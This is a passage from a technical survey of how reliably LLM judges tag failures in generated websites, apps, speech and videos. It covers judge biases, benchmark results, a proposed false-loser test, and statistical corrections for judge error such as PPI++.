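Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring on misleading answers but better on ordinary ones. The disadvantage was only about two points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, so it may be even smaller in newer models. The advantage on ordinary answers may be partly due to the scoring method, since two separate scores can easily tie even when a person has a preference. CriterAlign also predicted ordinary votes better by comparing programs directly than by checking them separately, so results on deliberately misleading answers aren't a good enough reason for a developer to give up comparison.

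Jeong's team also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on the misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but still chosen it. This is fairly good news for failure tagging, because a judge's list of defects can be right even when its verdict is wrong. It also supports leaving the overall winner out of the blind prompt.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found a similar difference between scoring and comparing in judges of recorded speech. They changed one property of a recording at a time and compared five judges' preferences with those of 15 listeners. They counted a tie as half a preference for each recording.

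| Change to the recording | Judges' preference for it | Listeners' preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 40% | 22% |

These preferences often did not appear when judges scored recordings one at a time. One judge gave the quieter and louder versions identical scores but preferred the louder one when comparing them directly. Length alone does not explain the preference for richer wording, because judges did not prefer a short recording padded with silence or repeated speech.

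Huo and colleagues treat the preference for loudness as an error because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. But the listeners also preferred the louder version, so "quieter than the winner" could accurately explain why an output lost a vote, even though it isn't a defect in the speech.

The judges were unlikely to give that reason. The researchers checked explanations from one judge for words about loudness and found none. Most explanations used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whichever property had changed. Repetition was a partial exception, which four judges mentioned in 5.7% to 27.9% of explanations. The researchers only searched for words, so "prosody" may sometimes have referred to the property that had changed. But a developer still couldn't tell from such a word whether to change the volume, the pace or the emotion.

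### Stable rankings and unreliable tags

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, give evidence against these worries. They had judges compare answers to questions with known solutions, then used the verdicts to rank the models. On four of five benchmarks, only 6–9% of model pairs were ordered differently than in a ranking by accuracy. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings. In nearly 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not have decided the verdict.

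Repetition after the final answer, which the paper calls echo, partly decided those verdicts. Some models don't stop when they have finished, and instead repeat the question or their solution. To test whether this influenced the judge, OpenAI's o3, the researchers appended three repetitions to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 preferred answer A 65% of the time with nothing added, 29% when the repetition was added to A, and 81% when it was added to B. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

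The prompt had asked which answer was more likely to be correct. If a judge rejected a correct answer for repetition, the tag "repeats itself" would describe a real flaw, but the tag "less accurate" would be wrong. The judge's verdicts still produced a good ranking, partly because repetition is more common in wrong answers.

Rankings can also survive because mistakes cancel out. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of websites from two models, and its bias toward longer pages reverses 200 verdicts, 100 against each model. Both models keep the same number of wins, so the ranking doesn't change. But 200 sites have tags explaining losses that should have been wins, and these tags can mislead a developer who uses them to decide what to repair.

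### A false-loser test

The most direct test for loss tagging is to tell the judge the truth about which output lost, then tell it the opposite. A developer would run the same pair through four separate conversations:

1. The prompt doesn't mention the vote.
2. The prompt correctly states which site lost.
3. The prompt names the other site as the loser.
4. The prompt repeats the correct statement, to measure how much the tags vary by chance.

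Everything else stays the same, including the order of the sites. In each run, the judge fills in the form from the blind bakery prompt. The earlier informed prompt wouldn't work here because it limits the judge to faults on which the loser is worse, so even a perfectly consistent judge should change its answers when the label changes.

The developer then counts the tags that first marked the true loser as worse but marked the true winner as worse under the false label. Both answers can't be right. Subtracting the reversals that also occur in the repeat run gives an estimate of how many tags follow the label:

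label-following rate = (reversals with the false label − reversals in the repeat run) / tags against the true loser in the first informed run

Suppose that 200 pairs produce 400 tags against the true losers. With the false label, 92 of these tags switch to the winners, compared with 12 in the repeat run. So about (92 − 12) / 400 = 20% of the tags depend on which output the judge was told had lost. The developer should separately count tags that change to "neither" or "unclear", and defects that go from absent to present, since a label can lead the judge to report a false defect without reversing a comparison.

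A low rate wouldn't prove that the tags are accurate, because a judge that called every site's text pale would also have a low rate. A high rate would be a good reason to switch to blind tagging or to lock the evidence before revealing the vote.

No published study appears to have run this test on failure tags for paired outputs. The closest is the tagging experiment by Brown and colleagues, which used notes about single outputs. The developer can reverse the recorded votes instead of collecting new ones, and testing 200 pairs would take 800 calls to the judge.

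## Websites, apps and videos: what the judge can observe

The false-loser test can show that a judge's tags don't depend on which output it was told had lost. The tags can still be wrong if the judge never saw the relevant part of the output. For a website, the judge may receive a screenshot, the source code, a recording of someone using the site, or the live site itself. The bakery site's "Order now" button shows what each one can hide:

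| Evidence | What it shows about the button | How the judge can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The button exists and its label is pale | A dead button looks the same as a working one |
| Source code | Whether any code responds to a click | The code may fail when it runs, or an invisible element may cover the button |
| Recording | What appeared on the screen after a click | Nobody may have clicked, or the order may have gone through without a visible change |
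| Live site | What happens when the judge clicks | The judge may click in the wrong place and conclude that the button is dead |

### Relabelling public votes

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested how much some of these kinds of evidence help. They started with 10,501 public votes on pairs of generated web apps and filtered them in four steps:

1. Removing repeated requests left 6,730 pairs.
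2. A language model removed requests that were harmful, unclear or involved little interaction, leaving 2,460.
3. Removing pairs in which a site didn't load or run properly left 1,713.
4. The researchers sampled 700 of these and removed more problem cases by hand, leaving 654.

The filtering makes the data cleaner but less like ordinary votes. The second step required an interaction score of at least 8 out of 10. A request for a bakery site would probably have been removed, because the filter's instructions gave a site for selling chocolate bars a 5. The third step removed sites that fail to load, although failing to load is one of the clearest reasons to lose a vote.

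Two of the researchers then used both sites in each pair, chose a winner or a tie, and replaced the original votes with their own labels. They did this because experts in an early trial on 100 pairs had often disagreed with the voters and with each other. In a second trial, on 50 pairs, the experts had a rubric.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
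| Expert and original voter, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Two experts, with a rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

Each rubric is a tree of yes-or-no checks on the site's purpose, visible elements and interactive behaviour. People wrote the rubrics for the trial, and each rubric took about 20 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest from the users' requests, with an average of 30 checks per site. Some of its checks were too broad or too specific, but agreement on a sample of the final labels was 89.7%.

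A failed check resembles a failure tag, but a check that a heading is present would pass on the losing bakery site even though the heading is hard to read.

Li and colleagues consider the original votes unreliable. Some of them surely are, but the new labels also measure something different. The annotators had to judge the sites by using them, and they generally put working features ahead of appearance. They would count the dead order button against the losing bakery site, although the voter in the example never clicked it. A judge that matches these labels can identify the better-built site but may still give the wrong reason for a visitor's vote against the other one.

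### Judges that rarely see a tie

GPT-4.1, the best of 17 models, matched 70.3% of the final labels when it compared the two sites directly, while people matched 84.6%. On pairs with a clear winner GPT-4.1 reached 83.5%, so most of its errors were on ties. Its two scores imply that it recognised only about 5 of the 109 ties.

The scoring rule was part of the cause. The judge gave each site 13 scores from 1 to 5, and a lead of two points out of 65 was enough to win. A developer who asked this judge for tags would get reasons for a loss in about a hundred pairs where the experts thought neither site was worse.

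Rubrics didn't help the judges much in direct comparisons. The judges did about as well when the prompt just asked which site was better. Even for people, most of the improvement from rubrics came from agreeing on when to call a tie.

### Reading the code and clicking the buttons

The judges relied mainly on the code. This table shows how often five of them matched the labels with different evidence:

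| Judge | First screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

Giving the judge a screenshot as well as the code gained at most 2.6 points. Appearance could matter more to voters than this suggests, because the researchers had selected interactive requests and told annotators to favour function, and the screenshot showed only the opening view.

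Li and colleagues had an AI agent, UI-TARS-1.5, click through each live site and check it against the rubric, then compared the two sites' results. This method matched 60.6% of the labels, no better than the stronger models did when they read the sites' code and scored each site separately.

A second test helps to explain why. It contains 502 small tasks, such as editing a question on a quiz site, and people had tried each one to see whether it worked. The researchers report how well the judges recognised working features. Their figures imply these results for broken ones:

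| Judge | Broken features it caught | Working features it called broken | Share of its fault reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, clicking | 81% | 30% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 57% | 10% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 49% | 6% | 86% |

The clicking agent found many more faults than the code readers but also raised many more false alarms. In one case it overlooked a "regenerate" button visible in its own screenshot and concluded that the task was impossible. The code readers often missed faults because they found code that looked relevant and assumed it worked. The agent and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, at 75.1%, so a developer who saw only that figure wouldn't know which kind of wrong tag to expect.

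Of the tasks that failed, 35.9% failed because an element didn't respond, like the bakery's dead button, and 30.9% because an element was missing. Another 15.2% failed because something earlier had gone wrong. For example, nobody could select an answer in a quiz that hadn't loaded, and tagging the answer buttons as dead would send the developer to the wrong part of the program. In about 8.5% of failures, the task itself was wrong, such as one that listed logging out as the expected result of scrolling through a chat.

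The researchers also combined the two approaches, counting an interactive feature as working if either the agent or the code reader found that it worked. Agreement with the labels rose by just over one point. When used for tagging, this rule counts a fault only if both judges find it, which reduces false alarms but loses every fault that either judge misses.

Judges also took the rubrics too literally. One rubric asked for a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", and the site had an equivalent row called "Presentation". People accepted it, but an LLM judge and the agent did not, even though the instructions said to allow different wording. A judge could similarly give a bakery site with a button marked "Buy bread" a "missing order button" tag.

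All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to the accuracy of current judges. More recent evaluations still find that judging an app requires using it. *WebCraftBench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 explore and score 6,273 generated apps, and concludes that a polished appearance does not show that an app's interactive features work reliably. Comments from annotators who compared apps for *WebCoder* (2026) show that disagreements were mainly about interactive requirements, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly.

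### Recordings of phone apps

A recording preserves what happened, but the judge still has to find the relevant moment. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, from August 2026, tests this with 931 records of AI agents attempting tasks in 68 Android apps. Each record includes the screenshots and the agent's actions. Two to four people labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing the disputed cases.

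Combining six judging methods with five models produced 30 judges, which were wrong in 9% to 24% of cases. The most accurate judge used a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the attempt. With GPT-5-mini, this method wrongly rejected 5% of successful attempts, while a method that used only the final screen rejected 38%. The prompts also differed, so the missing screenshots may not explain the whole gap.

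More screenshots didn't help when they had to be blurrier. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 very small ones.

To find out why judges fail, the researchers examined the attempts that at least four of five methods got wrong. They sorted these into seven root causes:

| Root cause | What the judge does | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
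|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | Relies on the final screen and misses an earlier success | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | Demands more than the task requires | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | Misses a success that the screen doesn't show | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | Rejects a success because no screen confirms it | 2 | 1 |
| Surface UI match | Accepts a screen that merely looks right | 8 | 17 |
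| Partial completion | Accepts an unfinished task | 5 | 27 |
| Constraint violation | Ignores a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest" | 5 | 27 |

The first four causes make a judge reject a success, and the other three make it accept a failure. GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict, and Qwen was much too lenient. If each judge tagged half of a developer's outputs, the two halves could seem to have very different faults.

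Some of these mistakes would remain even if the judge watched every frame. In one case, judges saw the right filename and text in a note-taking app, but the agent had never saved the note. Similarly, a bakery site might show a confirmation page without sending the order, or send the order without showing anything. A judge watching a recording could miss the first fault, and could label a working button as broken in the second case. The judge could only tell whether the order went through by checking the bakery's list of received orders.

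The researchers credit observable categories for the close agreement mentioned earlier, in which two people gave the same cause for 29 of 30 errors. But they didn't try vaguer categories for comparison. The raters also knew whether each attempt had really succeeded, which left them with three or four possible causes instead of seven. Because the categories describe judges' mistakes, the result doesn't show that people would agree as well about faults in the apps.

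### Ranking videos and finding their faults

Video adds sound and timing to what a judge must observe. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write programs that produce videos with sound, for 239 tasks. Three panels of LLM judges scored the results from 1 to 5. People compared pairs of the videos without knowing which agents had made them, and could answer "tie" or "both bad".

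The judges ranked the nine agents almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. On individual pairs with a clear human preference, they agreed with people only 73% of the time. Agreement was 63% when the two scores were within 0.2 points of each other and 86% when they were at least 0.5 points apart. A developer could therefore trust tags less when the scores are close.

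The scores were also barely lower when people called both videos bad, averaging 3.81, compared with 3.83 for pairs in which people chose a winner. This comparison covers only the scores, so the judges may still have listed faults in the bad videos. But a developer who checked only low-scoring videos for problems would miss most of the "both bad" pairs.

*LH-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast in websites that agents built from designs in the design program Figma. Human and LLM judgments divided the agents into the same stronger and weaker groups, but agreement on individual runs was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). The human votes came from a single expert, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste.

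Diao and colleagues also tested directly which faults a judge reports. They damaged copies of 30 videos in ten ways and showed 15 examples of each type of damage to Gemini 4 Argon, without telling it that anything was wrong.

| Planted fault | Reports that named it |
|---|---|
| Black frames, a grey box, heavy blur, a frozen picture or a mirrored picture | 15 of 15 for each |
| The soundtrack of another video | 15 of 15 |
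| The two halves in the wrong order | 15 of 15 |
| A period of silence | 7 of 15 |
| Sound delayed by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds | 0 of 15 for each |

The reports often praised the synchronisation of the videos with delayed sound, even though the judge received the full video with its soundtrack. A tag such as "sound out of sync" would have been useless with this judge. Each tag therefore needs its own planted-fault test, because a judge can miss a fault even when it has access to the evidence.

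The judge also didn't always mark the right item on a list when it noticed a fault. In every report on a mirrored or reordered video, it named the problem but still passed most of the specific checks that the problem should have affected. A tagging prompt limited to listed items could therefore miss faults that the same judge would mention in its own words, which is another reason to include an "other" tag with space for a description.

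The benchmark has about 13,000 checks, each labeled with the evidence needed to decide it. Of these, 69% need only the picture, 7% need only the sound, and 23% need both. One panel uses these labels to send the checks that involve sound to a model that accepts audio. Its other model receives only still frames and must answer "unknown" when the answer depends on what happened between frames.

The bakery tags could likewise each require specific evidence. The judge would need a screenshot for "low-contrast text" and views of both sites' photographs for "less appealing photographs". For "dead button", it would need the screen before and after a confirmed click, plus the site's code or order records to rule out the possibility that the click worked without visibly changing the screen. If the evidence for a tag is missing, the program can fill in "unclear" without calling the judge.

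### What the voter could observe

A developer also needs to know what the voter saw. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 designers, developers, researchers and other professionals to compare websites and apps made by ten AI tools. Participants chose the project they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and had to view each page in full screen before voting. This requirement prevents votes based only on a small preview, but it doesn't show whether participants clicked anything.

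Over 4,075 votes, the highest-ranked tool won 67.5% of its comparisons and the lowest-ranked won 38.9%. Experts therefore had clear preferences between tools, but their votes don't include reasons. From their own observations, Jung and colleagues describe the weaker tools' sites as generic, with repetitive card layouts and standard blue buttons, while the better ones had distinctive typography and working controls. They explicitly do not claim that losses cluster around faults such as poor spacing or hierarchy, and they plan to collect expert-labelled failures separately.

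*UI-Bench* is also weak evidence about LLM judges. It argues against relying on automated scores by citing earlier research on image metrics, which compare numerical representations of pictures. Those metrics can conflict with human taste, but they work very differently from a language model that examines a site and explains its verdict.

Users' follow-up requests can provide some of the missing information. DesignArena has an LLM judge score every follow-up request for how satisfied the user sounds, and publishes how often each model recovers after a user objects. This shows how a site uses such a judge, but is not evidence that the scores are accurate. For failure tagging, the requests themselves would be more useful than the scores, because if a user writes "the order button doesn't work", the developer knows that the user noticed the fault.

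## Turning tags into failure rates

Few users write down what went wrong, so a developer mostly has to work with overall rates, such as "the judge found a dead button on 30% of this model's sites". That rate includes the judge's mistakes, but the developer can estimate the true rate by having people check a sample of the sites. To find out whether dead buttons lose the model votes, the developer also needs tags on the winning sites and, eventually, new votes on repaired sites.

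### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity on a tag is the share of faulty sites that it tags, and its specificity is the share of fault-free sites that it leaves untagged. In the earlier test of website features, the clicking agent had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 70%, while GPT-4.1 had 57% and 90%. If 20% of a model's features were broken, the agent would tag about 40% of the features as broken and GPT-4.1 would tag about 19%.

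The judge tags some sites correctly and others by mistake, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Researchers often publish these judges' raw totals as if they were exact.

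Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, and examines 1,000 sites from each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the tag "dead button" | 30% | 24% |
| Corrected rate | 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23.1% | 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 13.8% |
| Correct tags | about 185 | about 111 |
| False tags | about 115 | about 129 |

More than half of model B's tags are false, because most of its sites have working buttons and the judge wrongly tags 15% of those. The correction gives a better total, but it doesn't identify which tags are wrong. It also widens the gap between the models from 6 points to 9.2.

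The formula doesn't always give a usable answer. With this judge, an observed rate of 12% would give a true rate of −4.6%, which means only that the fault is too rare for the judge to measure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. That judge flagged nothing in one batch, although people confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover faults that a judge never reports, and the same problem affected the video judge that missed every delayed soundtrack.

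False tags matter most when a fault is rare. As a rule of thumb, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends applying the correction once the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a tag on 2% of sites, the judge reaches that threshold by wrongly tagging 1 in 500 working sites.

### How a small human sample limits the result

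The developer doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and has to estimate them from sites that people have checked. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n sites, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-checked sites with and without the fault. The approximate margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

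Suppose people check a random sample of 200 further sites from model A and find the fault on 46 of them. Correcting for the judge's mistakes changes the estimated rate from 30%, plus or minus 2.8 points, to 23.1%, plus or minus 9.0 points. Tagging more sites with the judge would reduce the uncertainty only a little, because most of it comes from the 200 human labels.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, partly because the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Arena votes, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true rate at least 95% of the time.

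If people have to check 200 sites anyway, the developer could report how many of those sites have the fault. That gives 23%, plus or minus 5.8 points, which is more precise than the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, human labels alone do better whenever both are below about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, so many failure tags would be too rare for it to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

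A method called PPI++ combines the two sources instead of choosing between them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all other sites − judge's rate in the sample)

If people find the fault on 23% of the sampled sites, and the judge tags it on 32% of those sites but 30% of the others, the sample probably has slightly too many faulty sites. With λ = 0.5, the estimate drops by half of that two-point gap, to 22%. The program chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is near zero for a poor judge. For model A, the margin would be about 4.9 points.

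PPI++ requires a human-labelled sample that represents the sites under study. The older formula doesn't, so when a fault is rare, a developer can add more faulty sites to the sample, provided the judge recognises the fault as reliably in those sites as in others. Checking only the sites that the judge tagged would not work, because the sample would contain none of the faults the judge missed.

Developers sometimes only need to know whether a fault is rare enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model. If the limit for dead buttons is 20%, the example judge would tag 28% of sites from a model exactly at the limit, so a model needs an observed rate clearly below 28% to pass. If the developer knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the cut-off would be 25.7%, and model B would pass with 24%. With accuracy estimated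 from 200 human labels, the cut-off drops to about 23%, and model B fails. Feng and colleagues call this loss from not knowing the judge's accuracy the "oracle gap". An ordinary test on the human labels alone would pass model B if people found the fault on 28 of the 200 sites.

Another way to estimate the uncertainty is bootstrapping: draw many random samples from the data, with replacement, and repeat the calculation on each. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, resamples both the judge's results and the human-labelled data. Resampling only the judge's results would make the uncertainty interval too narrow.

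### Comparing two models

The corrected gap of 9.2 points between models A and B assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' sites. Suppose model A tends to use slow animations, which the judge sometimes mistakes for dead buttons. The judge's specificity might then be 82.5% on A's sites and 90% on B's. If 20% of each model's sites actually had dead buttons, the judge would report them on 30% of A's sites and 24% of B's. The true gap would be zero, so the correction would have increased the error from 6 points to 9.2.

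*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
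| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Separate corrections avoided that error but were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model, but its interval did not contain that model's true lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model. This is the denominator of the correction, and it equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose tags carry no information. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning about comparing the two models. But similar values don't guarantee a good comparison. On maths questions, the difference between the two models' values was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points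 into an apparent deficit of 8.9.

Using model A's 200 human labels to correct both website models' failure rates gives a gap of 9.2 points, with an interval of about 3 to 15. Checking 200 sites from each model and correcting each rate separately gives an interval of −3 to 22. The first interval is narrower only because it assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models.

### Tagging the winners too

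A corrected rate measures how common a fault is, but a common fault may have little to do with losing. In a case from *WebCraftBench*, a person preferred a polished page, even though its game crashed, over a plainer page with a working Sudoku. A developer who tagged only the losing page would miss that the winner had the more serious fault.

Suppose a blind judge checks both sites in 1,000 pairs for low-contrast text:

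| | Winner has the tag | Winner does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser has the tag | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| Loser does not | 130 | 470 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The judge tagged 40% of the losers but also 35% of the winners, so the tagged problem may be a less important cause of losing than the 40% alone suggests. The 220 pairs in which both sites have the tag are little help in explaining why one site lost, unless the text is much paler on one of them, and the 470 pairs without the tag are no help. In the remaining 310 pairs, only one site has the tag, and that site lost 180 times, or 58%. If the tag had nothing to do with losing, we would expect about 155 losses. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

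Pale text is tagged in 400 losers, but if the sites were otherwise equally good, the calculation used earlier for dead buttons gives only about 180 − 155 = 25 pairs in which it changed the result.

The judge must not know which site won, because its mistakes need to be equally common on winners and losers. Suppose that 30% of both groups have pale text, and the judge finds 80% of them. A judge that knows the result might look harder for faults in the losers and wrongly tag 20% of their fault-free sites, compared with 10% for the winners. It would tag 38% of the losers and 31% of the winners. This 7-point gap is larger than the one in the table, even though pale text has no connection with losing.

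Blind tagging doesn't remove the judge's mistakes, and they can hide a strong pattern even when they are spread evenly between winners and losers. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, and its errors on the two sites are independent, the table above could arise when only about 77 pairs really differ and the site with pale text loses every time. All 130 pairs in which only the winner has the tag would then be the judge's mistakes. The observed 58% is therefore compatible with a true figure of 100%, so a developer should have people check the 310 pairs before deciding that the fault hardly matters.

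### Repairing the fault and voting again

Even accurate tags can't establish what caused a loss. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on French-language answers, found that models using more formatting lost more of their rating after an adjustment for style (a correlation of −0.98). We can't tell from the votes whether voters like formatting for its own sake or whether formatting is part of what makes an answer good.

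An experiment can test whether a tagged fault caused the loss. The developer repairs that fault on the losing site, changes nothing else, and asks new people to compare the repaired site with the original winner. Li and colleagues point out in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that rewriting an output can invalidate an existing vote, because the voter judged the unedited version.

The unchanged site needs new votes as well. The developer chose these sites because they had lost, and some of them lost narrowly or to an unusual voter, so they will win some of the new votes without any repair. As in the earlier test of stated reasons, there should also be a third version with an unrelated edit of similar size. With 200 pairs and one new vote on each version, the results might be:

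| Version of the losing site | Wins against the original winner |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70 (35%) |
| Unrelated edit | 74 (37%) |
| Order button repaired | 90 (45%) |

Without the first row, the developer might credit the repair with all 90 wins. The repair's win rate was 8 percentage points higher than the unrelated edit's, with an interval of roughly −2 to 18, so 200 pairs are too few to be confident that the repair helped. A larger test would measure the average effect of a working button, but it wouldn't show why any one person voted as they did.

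*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an experiment can be without an unrelated edit for comparison. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of a language model's answers, but rephrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of gender bias. Human voters may be less sensitive to wording than a model, but that needs to be checked.

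### What people preferred in controlled rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a similar experiment on text, adding suspected flaws instead of repairing them. GPT-4o produced two versions of an answer that were meant to differ in only one feature, such as length or technical jargon. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the result.

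Excluding ties and three-way splits, people preferred the version with more jargon in 19 of 91 pairs (20.9%) and the longer version in 30 of 89 (33.7%). Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time.

The ordinary votes and the experiment therefore give opposite results for jargon. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expert knowledge, while the experiment added jargon without the knowledge. Another, which Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, is that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. The two percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differed.

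In the Arena votes analysed in *Feedback Forensics*, the more verbose answer won 58% of the time. However, a losing answer tagged "too short" may have lost because it was missing content, and a developer who responded to the tag by padding the answer would probably lose more votes.

In the same experiment, LLM judges preferred the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so new votes should come from people.

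### Changes that nobody asked for

A rewrite can change more than the intended feature. In the published example for length, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles. The long answer uses the phrase "muscular fortification", recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day, and mentions cortisol. A person who dislikes the long answer may be reacting to its wording rather than its length.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which could be mistaken for a penalty on opening vowels.

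Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer because neither contains typos. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method for the pairs they showed to people, but it works only if both rewrites make similar unintended changes. GPT-4o tends to correct typos whatever it has to rewrite, so those corrections cancel out. Extra facts added to lengthen an answer may not cancel out, because the model may remove them when it shortens the answer again.

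On the bakery site, a coding model asked to repair the order button might also darken the pale text. The developer could then have the model make a second version by disabling the repaired button, and ask voters to compare both versions with the winner. Both should have the darker text, so a difference in their results would be better evidence about the button.

Someone should also check that the edit made the intended change. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes using a coding model to add specific usability flaws to websites. On 73% of the sites, at least two-thirds of raters agreed that the flaw was of the intended type. On the rest, an experiment might have measured the effect of a different flaw, or of no flaw that raters could agree on.

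A button is fairly easy to repair without changing anything else, but fixing a "generic template-like layout" also changes the spacing, the order of the content and perhaps the photographs. New votes could show that people prefer the redesigned site, but not which of these changes they liked.
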